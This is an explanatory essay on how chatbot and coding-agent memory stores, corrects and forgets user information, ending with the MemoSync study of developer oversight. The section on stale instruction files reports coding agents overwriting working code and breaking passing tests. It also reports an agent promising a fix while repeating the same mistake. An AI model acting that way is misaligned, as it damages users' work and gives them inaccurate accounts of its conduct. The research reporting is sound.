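She could edit the saved memory, or type into the summary that she prefers the window and wanted the aisle only while her knee was sore. ChatGPT would then have a more accurate statement to use for her next booking. But the March chat and the email would not change, and ChatGPT could still use both.

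She could also select "Don't mention this again" in the summary. OpenAI says this reduces future references to the information but does not delete its source. The option suits true but unwelcome details, such as the name of a former partner. It would not tell ChatGPT that Ana prefers the window, and it could make her problem harder to find if ChatGPT kept suggesting aisle seats but stopped mentioning the preference it was relying on.

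Deleting the saved memory would stop ChatGPT from using that entry, but every mention of the aisle in past conversations would remain. To remove the information completely, Ana would have to delete both the saved memory and the March chat, and check the summary, her other chats, her files and any connected apps. ChatGPT would still have no record that she prefers the window. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

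If Ana deleted only the March chat, the saved memory would remain because ChatGPT stores it separately. OpenAI's *memory and new controls for ChatGPT* already said in 2024 that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that users had to delete the memory itself.

Claude now works in much the same way. An earlier version combined the user's chats into one summary, which it updated every 24 hours, so deleting a chat also removed its content from the summary. Claude now saves topics as separate entries, which remain when the user deletes the chat. These entries are easier to read and correct, but users have to delete them separately.

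ChatGPT has a more drastic option, "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but leaves past chats in place. If Ana later turned memory back on, ChatGPT could work out the aisle preference again from the March chat.

### What the summary and Sources leave out

Ana can correct only what she can find. OpenAI calls the memory summary a "high-level view" and says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The older version lists its entries more explicitly, and some users can switch back to it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user who had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" called the change disruptive. The summary is a poor substitute for saved memories when someone relies on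 fixed instructions, because a background process keeps revising it.

ChatGPT can also show which memories it used for a particular reply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced this feature in May. When ChatGPT personalises a reply, a Sources panel may list the saved memories, past chats, files or emails that contributed to it, and users can correct or delete some of these there. This is close to what Ana needed when she asked about the Lisbon booking. Claude offers something narrower, with links to any earlier chats it refers to.

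But OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, it may show some of the most relevant past chats instead of every chat that ChatGPT searched and used, so the list could be faithful but incomplete. If it showed Ana only the saved memory, she might correct that entry and never learn that ChatGPT had also read the March chat.

ChatGPT's temporary chats, which users can start with or without access to their existing memories, offer a rough way to test whether memory affected a reply. Ana could ask for a flight to Lisbon in two temporary chats, one with her memories and one without. If ChatGPT suggested an aisle seat only in the chat with memories, a memory probably led to the suggestion. She would need to repeat the test a few times because a language model's replies vary. The test would not show which memory was responsible, because it turns them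 all off together.

### What ChatGPT saves without being asked

Dash reported that 96% of memories were created without a request from the user, who may later have to correct them. Dash identified requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "save". This method would miss requests phrased differently, so the true share of unrequested memories may be slightly lower.

Dash had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the entries by content. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained data that the law protects more strictly, such as information about health or religion. Just over half of the participants had at least one entry with this more strictly protected data. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average, so these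 figures are approximate.

Its labels for psychological information were more reliable, matching the human ones 93% of the time. By its labels, 52% of the entries described a user's state of mind. One recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Most of the psychological entries concerned desires, a category broad enough to include a preference for aisle seats.

ChatGPT rarely made things up, but its entries sometimes went beyond what the user had said. GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased from the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. Dash reported 84% of entries as directly grounded, but used a looser test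 that looked for an entry's words in the user's past conversations and earlier memories. The match fell to 47% when the test used only the message that had triggered the entry.

### Access and correction under EU law

Dash could study these entries because people had requested copies of their data from OpenAI under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation and then donated the files. The right of access therefore gave them at least some of what ChatGPT had inferred about them, including the note about Nirvana. Dash found the entries in the conversation records, as messages to the tool that saved them, but a process that revises memory in the background might leave no such messages. Users might then need a different kind of record to see the resulting inferences.

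The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which does not exclude inferences. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that this can include opinions, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. A false inference about Ana should therefore fall under the right to correction in Article 16, though what counts as false depends on the purpose of the record. The court also said that candidates could not use this right to correct wrong answers after an exam, because the errors accurately showed what they had known at the time. By similar reasoning, "prefers the aisle" is inaccurate even though "asked for an aisle seat in March" is accurate.

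### How users think the memory works

The right to correct a memory entry does little for users who don't know the entry exists. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought chatbot memory worked, using ChatGPT as the main example. They found four mental models.

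- **A memory for one chat:** the assistant forgets everything when the conversation ends. One participant said it could remember things only "in the same dialogue window".
- **Part of the training data:** the developer adds users' conversations to the data from which the model learns.
- **Active note-taking:** the assistant summarises what users tell it, or picks out important points and stores them separately.
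- **No clear idea:** many participants said they did not know how it worked. One of them was an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

These beliefs could affect what users do about a mistake. Someone who thinks each chat has its own memory might start a new chat to get rid of the aisle preference, which would not work. Someone who thinks the model has absorbed the preference in training might assume that nothing can remove it. The note-taking model is closest to how saved memories work, and it would lead Ana to look for the stored note.

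The belief about training is partly right, which may make it hard to correct. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves a setting on. This training is separate from the memory that personalises replies, but users have little reason to distinguish the two.

Eighteen interviews can show a range of beliefs but not how common each one is. Some participants had not used the memory feature, so they were guessing how it works, and regular users might understand it better. ChatGPT's memory has also changed since the interviews, and a summary that updates automatically may be harder to picture than a list of notes.

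### What people do when they want an assistant to forget

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) observed how people tried to remove something from a chatbot's memory. The 15 participants used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted it to forget something. Each sent a prepared message containing sensitive information to a mock-up of a chatbot with an ordinary memory page, then imagined that they didn't want the chatbot to keep that information. They could do whatever they thought appropriate.

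Only three participants found the memory page without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. ChatGPT and Claude both accept requests to forget, but the memory systems that Goel and colleagues tested often failed to carry them out. Deleting the conversation may leave the memory in place, as it does in ChatGPT and Claude.

Even participants who found the right controls were unsure what the controls had done. One deleted the memory entries and the conversation to "cover my bases", but still didn't know whether the AI could use what they had said. Another asked the chatbot whether it could recall the information it was supposed to have forgotten.

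Xu and colleagues built a system called FENCE to spare users this work. They first surveyed 146 people about 179 occasions when the respondents had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the answers into 15 categories. Some categories, such as health, already have special legal protection, but others, such as negative views of oneself and conflicts with friends, usually do not. FENCE users choose in advance which categories to protect. A language model checks each message, and if it finds a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory. By default, it also deletes the conversation after 24 hours, though users can override both decisions.

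The same 15 people tried FENCE and the ordinary memory page, in varying order. With FENCE, the median rating rose from 3 to 4 for trust and from 3.5 to 4.5 for understanding how the memory behaved. Reported mental effort did not fall significantly. These ratings are a small group's impressions from a one-hour session, not evidence that the participants' information was safer. FENCE's setup explained how it would treat protected and ordinary chats, which may account for some of the gain in understanding.

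On 1,300 test messages, the model that FENCE used to check messages found about 82% of the sensitive categories that the researchers had marked, and about a third of the categories it reported were wrong. Participants also objected to losing a whole conversation because of one sensitive remark.

FENCE might have prevented Ana's problem by accident. Her sore knee counts as health information, so if she had selected that category, FENCE would have kept the March chat out of memory, including the aisle seat. But it would not have helped if she had just changed her mind about where to sit. Choosing categories in advance keeps out kinds of information that users never want stored, but ordinary preferences that later become wrong still need correcting.

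### Whether the assistant acts on a correction

Correcting a memory entry helps only if the model receives the new fact and uses it. Researchers have mostly tested this with facts that change during a conversation, because they cannot easily inspect or control a commercial product's memory.

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested models on 78 questions about facts that someone had stated and later updated, such as where a friend lived. In one condition, the model could read all the relevant conversations. In the other, it kept notes of up to 300 characters, rewrote them after each conversation, and answered from the notes alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full conversations and 77% with the notes. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy fell from 82% to 63%.

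Three hundred characters is only a few sentences, far less than a commercial assistant can store, so Patel also tried a larger memory. When the history grew from about two conversations to 48, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%, and it stayed at 28% when the model could keep about 7,150 characters of notes. The larger test had only 25 questions and used an older model, so it does not show whether more space would help current assistants.

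Many of the errors also came from losing the new fact rather than repeating the old one. When asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. If an assistant lost Ana's correction, that could be as bad for her as ignoring it. Patel tested only facts that had changed, so the results cannot show whether updated facts are harder to retain than others.

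*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether assistants use outdated information. Its test, Memora, simulates conversations with ten invented people over a week, a month or three months. In the longest version, each person has almost 2,000 conversations, in which they add, change and withdraw facts about themselves. The assistant must then recall information, reason from it or make a recommendation.

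Memora's score rewards an answer for including current facts and penalises it for using outdated ones:

score = *p* − *w*(1 − *a*), with a minimum of 0

Here *p* is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and *a* is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The weight *w* is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts to check. Suppose a travel recommendation for Ana should reflect three current preferences and avoid two outdated ones, including a preference for aisle seats. If it reflects two of the current preferences but suggests an aisle seat, it scores 2/3 − 2/5 × (1 − 1/2), or about 0.47. Without the penalty, it would score 0.67.

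Uddin and colleagues tested four language models that read as much of the conversation history as would fit, and six programs that stored and retrieved memories. The table gives some of the scores out of 100.

| System | Recall, one week | Recall, three months | Recommendations, one week | Recommendations, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reading the history | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
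| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 |

The memory programs generally got worse as the history grew, and they relied more on outdated facts. With all three kinds of task added together, for a maximum of 300 points, the average penalty rose from 18.2 points after a week to 29.5 after three months.

Uddin and colleagues examined 25 failed recommendations from the best memory program and attributed 16 to outdated memories that it should have stopped using. One simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the program recommended a historical biography. Ana's aisle seat is likewise a recommendation based on an old preference. Failures of recall, by contrast, came mainly from retrieving only some of the relevant facts.

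The scores are a poor guide to how ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude would do. All six memory programs used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to write their answers, and it may have failed to use good memories. The users were simulated, and they changed their minds in conversation instead of editing a memory page. Still, the growing penalty suggests that having more to remember doesn't necessarily improve an assistant's understanding of its user.

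*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model can give the old answer even when its memory has supplied the new one. The study uses a test of numbered statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. One statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so "Kyd" is the right answer. According to *Ground Truth First* (2026), Mem0 scored 18 on a version of this test, and another memory system, Zep, scored 7. The test is harder than Ana's case because Beaumarchais really did write the play, so the model's general knowledge favours the old answer, while nothing it learned in training should favour the aisle for Ana.

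The way a memory records a change may also matter. In *Ground Truth First*, the model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 when a system kept old and new versions of a fact as separate records, and 79 when the change was described in ordinary prose. The separate records showed the model the outdated value again. The difference is only seven answers, but it suggests that Ana should replace her old entry instead of adding a second one. One sentence could record that she wanted the aisle in March because of her knee and now prefers the window.

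OpenAI has tested how well ChatGPT itself stays up to date. On questions whose right answer changes over time, such as those about a trip that has since ended, its success rate rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Patel gives the 2024 figure as 9.4% and notes that OpenAI has not released the test or its methods. The test does not measure how often ChatGPT follows a correction that a user has typed into the summary.

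The clearest outside audit of commercial assistants, by Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, found deletion incomplete in all five it tested. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people talked over 14 days with an AI companion that was meant to carry their corrections into later conversations. Participants rated it as more helpful over time, but noticed that it sometimes forgot corrections and repeated its advice. A user who checked the memory page right after making a change could easily miss this failure, because it appears only in later conversations.

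## MemoSync, an experiment on shared control of a coding agent's memory

A memory page lists what an assistant has stored, but users also need to know which entries it is using for the current task and whether it is following them. This especially matters with a coding agent, which may change dozens of files before its user looks at the result. MemoSync, a research system from November 2026, shows developers how the agent is using its memory and lets them intervene while it works.

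### Memory as something to handle

Two earlier systems displayed an agent's memory on screen. *droidlet* (Pratik, Chintala and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform from Facebook for building robots and virtual agents. Its dashboard includes a map showing where the agent recorded each object in its memory. If a user types "go to the chair", the robot searches its memory for an object labelled "chair" and drives to the recorded location. If it finds none, it asks for clarification. When the vision software has failed to recognise a chair, the user can add the label on the dashboard, and the next search will find it. The developers wanted eventually to pair every display of the agent's state with a tool for correcting it.

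*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots by turning each piece of a conversation into an object that users could edit, delete, reorder or drag into another conversation. Users could also hide an object from the model without deleting it, or have a language model merge several objects into a summary. Ana could have hidden her aisle request while booking the Lisbon flight and restored it if her knee got worse. The paper left user studies to future work, so it shows what such controls might look like but not whether people use them well.

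Users of Memory Sandbox could see exactly what the model would receive. This helps in a short conversation, but a coding agent may carry hundreds of instructions from one session to the next.

### How developers lose track of memory files

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Developers therefore write standing instructions in a text file, which the agent's software loads into the context every time. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex uses AGENTS.md. A typical file describes where the code is, how to test it and which conventions to follow.

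According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, an instruction file in the user's personal settings folder applies to all of that user's projects, while one in a project folder applies only to that project. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. It also warns that the instructions are "context, not enforced configuration", and that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two that conflict. Users can list the files loaded in a session, but the list doesn't show which lines Claude relied on.

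Some agents also write their own notes. Claude Code users can edit these notes freely, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises Codex users not to rely on editing the generated files by hand. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, shares some memories between agents. For example, one agent can learn a format for log files, and another can verify that memory before applying it (GitHub, 2026). When Copilot asks permission to save a memory, it now shows whether the memory is a personal preference or a fact visible to everyone working on the project, according to a May update from GitHub (2026). A similar prompt could have shown Ana that her assistant was about to apply one request to all her trips.

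Files that developers maintain themselves tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 of them and found that the median update to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every type of file. In a survey of 99 developers by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, 78% said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors. They usually added a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule, as if Ana had written "never book the aisle" underneath "prefers the aisle". But most files are short enough to read. The median length in *Agent READMEs* was about 340 to 540 words, depending on the agent, so losing track is probably a problem mainly for heavier users.

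Entries can also become outdated. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, found that the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects referred to code that no longer existed. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders and estimated that only 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the README files that projects write for people. The two results are compatible, because a project with many correct references still counts towards the 23% if one is out of date.

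Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 such rules and found that the project's code already broke 33 of them on the day someone wrote them. Many of these rules seem to describe a design the team wants but the code has not yet reached.

An outdated instruction can lead a coding agent to break working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, so its users would have received an accurate report only after it had written the wrong code. Codex changed working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of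 its 80 runs, and 17 of those runs broke tests that had passed before.

Xu and Wu largely solved this with one sentence in the user's instruction file, an instruction to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the file was the outdated source in every test project. If a rule describes a design the team is still working towards, the same instruction would lead the agent to copy the old code. Someone who knows the project has to decide which source is right, and can do so only if they learn of the conflict in time.

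### What developers wanted to see

Before building their system, Zhang, Li and colleagues (*MemoSync*, 2026) interviewed 12 developers and reviewed their memory files and past conversations with agents. As the files grew, 11 of the 12 rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent followed. One opened Codex's automatic memory and found more than a thousand lines. Seven had asked an agent to repeat what it remembered, which works only if the agent describes its memory accurately. Another developer had asked why the agent ignored a rule, and "it just said sorry, I'll fix it" before making the same mistake again.

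Zhang and colleagues describe this as a problem of metamemory, a psychological term for people's knowledge and control of their own memory. Someone who notices that they haven't memorized a name can rehearse it. With a coding agent, the developer judges what is worth remembering, but the software stores and retrieves it, so the developer may never notice that something has gone wrong.

### How MemoSync handles a task

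The paper's example is Ben, a developer whose online shop accepts PayPal. He asks the agent to add a second payment service, Stripe. Before the work starts, MemoSync proposes changes to the agent's memory and saves only those Ben approves.

MemoSync first suggests new entries from the conversation, each with a scope. Ben accepts "All amounts in this project settle in USD" for the whole project and a technical detail about the server for this session only. MemoSync then looks for useful entries from his other projects. One is about recalculating an order's total before charging the customer through Stripe. MemoSync reduces it to a general principle, never to trust a total sent by the customer's browser, and rewrites that principle for the shop. Ben can compare all three versions before accepting the last one.

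The final part of the review covers existing entries that conflict, repeat each other or look outdated. Ben keeps a rule that prices are whole numbers of cents and retires a conflicting one that uses decimal dollars. He also keeps an entry about a PayPal test account that MemoSync had flagged as outdated, because he still needs it.

MemoSync then lists the entries it would give the agent for this request, with a prediction of how the agent will use each one. Ben can remove entries, add others or ask for changes in plain language. He confirms six, and the agent starts work.

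As the agent writes, it cites entries by their identifiers, and Ben can point at a citation to read the entry. He sees the agent report that it is taking the order total from the browser's request, even though it cites the rule against trusting that total. He stops the agent and types a correction, and the agent continues from there with the correction in effect.

When the agent has finished, an audit gives each entry one of four verdicts:

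- The agent violated it.
- It shaped what the agent did.
- It did not apply to the task.
- It had no visible effect.

On Ben's next request, the audit finds that the agent charged a test order as 12.5 instead of 1250 cents. He follows a link to the evidence and makes the rule about cents mandatory for the next turn. Between tasks, he can edit entries on a board with separate columns for personal, project and session memories, or in a text file that MemoSync keeps in sync with the board.

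These displays differ in how far Ben can rely on them. The list of selected entries records what the program gave the model. The model writes the citations itself, as instructed, and it might leave one out or cite an entry that made no difference. The audit reviews the whole exchange in a separate copy of the conversation, so it can find violations that the agent did not mention. It can compare "12.5" with the rule about cents, but "shaped" is a claim about causes, and MemoSync does not test it by rerunning the task without the entry. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the audit's verdicts were right.

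### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with two simpler arrangements. They recruited 132 participants online, 44 for each group, all of whom had used an AI coding assistant before. All participants worked with Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Flash.

In the automatic group, the software created and updated up to 50 memory entries without asking. Participants saw a summary, as ChatGPT's users do, and could request changes but not edit individual entries. In the file group, participants and the agent shared a text file that both could edit. At every turn, the software inserted all the active entries for the automatic group and the whole file for the file group, whereas MemoSync inserted only the entries selected for that turn.

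Each participant built two websites, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, in varying order. Each site took two sessions. The first covered features such as searching and browsing, and the second extended the same code, for example with payments. Participants had to describe the requirements in their own words because the software blocked them from copying the brief. The study took about two hours.

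After each session, participants saw every stored entry and rated from 1 to 5 how closely it matched what they wanted the agent to remember. A rating *q* gave an agreement score of (*q* − 1)/4, so a 4 counted as 75%. Participants also chose the scope they wanted for each entry. In the combined measure of content and scope, an entry kept its agreement score if its stored scope matched that choice and otherwise scored zero.

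Participants also rated how far the agent had applied each entry. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the same thing by examining the finished code, and the difference between the two ratings was used as the measure of the participant's error. Its ratings agreed with the researchers' final judgments on 97.5% of a sample of 200 entries.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
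|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between stored and wanted content | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Gap between believed and actual use, in rating points | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Times participants checked the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times participants approved or changed something | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

MemoSync did significantly better than both alternatives on the first three measures. Its users made many more checks and changes, but the groups did not differ significantly in reported workload, usability ratings or time on the tasks. A further test ruled out a medium difference in workload, though not a small one.

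The counts of checks and changes partly reflect the design, because MemoSync kept making proposals and each approval counted as a change. They do not show that its users were more inclined to maintain the memory unprompted. Paid participants in a two-hour study may also mind interruptions less than developers with a deadline.

### Where the better task scores came from

The task score was based on 30 tests of the finished websites, such as whether a search returned the right apartments. MemoSync users' websites passed the equivalent of about 18 tests, compared with 14 in the automatic group and 15 in the file group. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent alone, with no developer and no accumulated memory, it scored about 50%, or 15 tests. Automatic memory with a developer therefore showed no visible benefit over the agent alone, although the agent worked differently in the solo runs and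 the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

It is less clear that MemoSync users did better because they supervised the memory. They were already ahead of both other groups in the first session, when there were no earlier sessions to remember. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MemoSync extracted and selected useful information from the first turn onwards. Software could do much of that without a developer's approval. Reviewing proposals may also have helped by making people think harder about what they wanted, but the experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that used MemoSync with every proposal approved automatically.

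Some evidence suggests that the advantage grew as memories accumulated. Between the last two sessions, the MemoSync group gained 3.8 percentage points relative to the average for the same tasks, while the automatic group lost 9.3 and the file group lost 5.9. But the difference between the MemoSync and file groups was not quite statistically significant, and all three groups had changed by similar amounts between the earlier sessions.

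### Did users know what the agent remembered?

The agreement scores cover only entries that the agent had stored. An agent that stored one entry the user wanted and left out ten important ones would score 100%. MemoSync users could also reject or rewrite proposals before anyone asked them whether the entries matched their wishes. Filtering out unwanted entries is a benefit of the system, but the score doesn't account for anything useful that the filtering removed.

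When the measure included scope, MemoSync scored 69.0% and the shared file 50.0%, a significant difference. MemoSync's average was also higher than automatic memory's, but not significantly so, which is disappointing for a system that asks users to choose a scope for each entry. Zhang and colleagues point out that both projects were rental sites built with the same tools, so carrying everything over between them did little harm. The experiment therefore left few opportunities for scope mistakes like the one in Ana's booking.

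Participants also rated how completely the agent remembered each entry. On this measure of knowledge, MemoSync users averaged 93.6%, the automatic group 87.1% and the file group 76.2%. But the questionnaire listed only entries the agent had fully stored, so the right answer was always 5, "fully remembered". Anyone who gave that answer every time would have received full marks for content without knowing anything about the memory. MemoSync users may have known more, or they may have been more confident. Adding a few plausible entries that the agent had never stored would have distinguished knowledge from confidence.

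The question about each entry's scope did not have this flaw, because the right answer varied. MemoSync users scored 76.2% on that question and the automatic group scored 70.5%, but the difference was not significant.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MemoSync improved agreement mainly by improving users' knowledge of the memory. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference in agreement between two groups came from a difference in their knowledge scores. MemoSync's estimated effect through knowledge was 20.2 percentage points compared with the shared file (95% interval 9.18 to 30.63) and 11.0 points compared with automatic memory (95% interval 0.01 to 21.50, which barely excludes zero).

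The analysis was exploratory and has the same weakness as the knowledge score. Participants who tended to give high ratings would have scored well on both knowledge and agreement, which would link the two measures even if neither affected the other. The researchers also assigned people to systems rather than to levels of knowledge, so the analysis can't establish whether knowledge or agreement came first.

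The gap between believed and actual use is better evidence because it compares participants' beliefs with the code. All three groups could inspect what the agent had stored, but only MemoSync users saw which entries it selected and cited, and whether the audit found that it had followed them. Their beliefs were off by about half as much as the other groups'. Errors were small in all three groups, since the agent applied most of what participants wanted. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the citations from that of the audit. It does suggest that people learn something from seeing how the agent uses its memory that they would not learn from a list of entries.

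### A week of ordinary work

Zhang and colleagues then gave MemoSync to nine developers for a week of work on their own projects. Three mostly inspected the selected entries and the records before deciding whether to intervene. Five tended to edit entries directly or mark them as compulsory, and one combined the two approaches. One developer who preferred editing said the agent usually went wrong only in particular places, so adjusting one entry was easier than rewriting the whole request. Another had previously kept a memory file of more than 2,000 lines, which was far too long to review.

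The records were useful to people who had stopped watching the agent. One developer left it working, wrote part of a paper, and came back to find that the audit had flagged an entry the agent had not followed. Under the old way of working, the developer said, "I would have just moved on and missed this deviation". Another developer saw the agent cite the wrong entry and stopped it immediately.

Six of the nine volunteers let the agent work for longer stretches later in the week, and some said they had become more willing to delegate. That could be appropriate reliance if the agent had learned their requirements, or it could be growing complacency. The study did not measure whether they missed more errors as they delegated more. A one-week study of nine people using a new tool also can't show whether people would keep reviewing entries for months.

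Several of them already wanted fewer confirmations. Two thought the agent should follow simple instructions without asking. One stated a preference for a variable naming style and expected MemoSync to save it as a personal preference straight away. Another wanted the audit to repair errors without waiting for approval.

These are reasonable requests, but the program would have to recognise when a preference is as simple as it looks. Ana explicitly asked for an aisle seat, and the program would have had to ask whether this applied to later trips to find out that she wanted it just for March.
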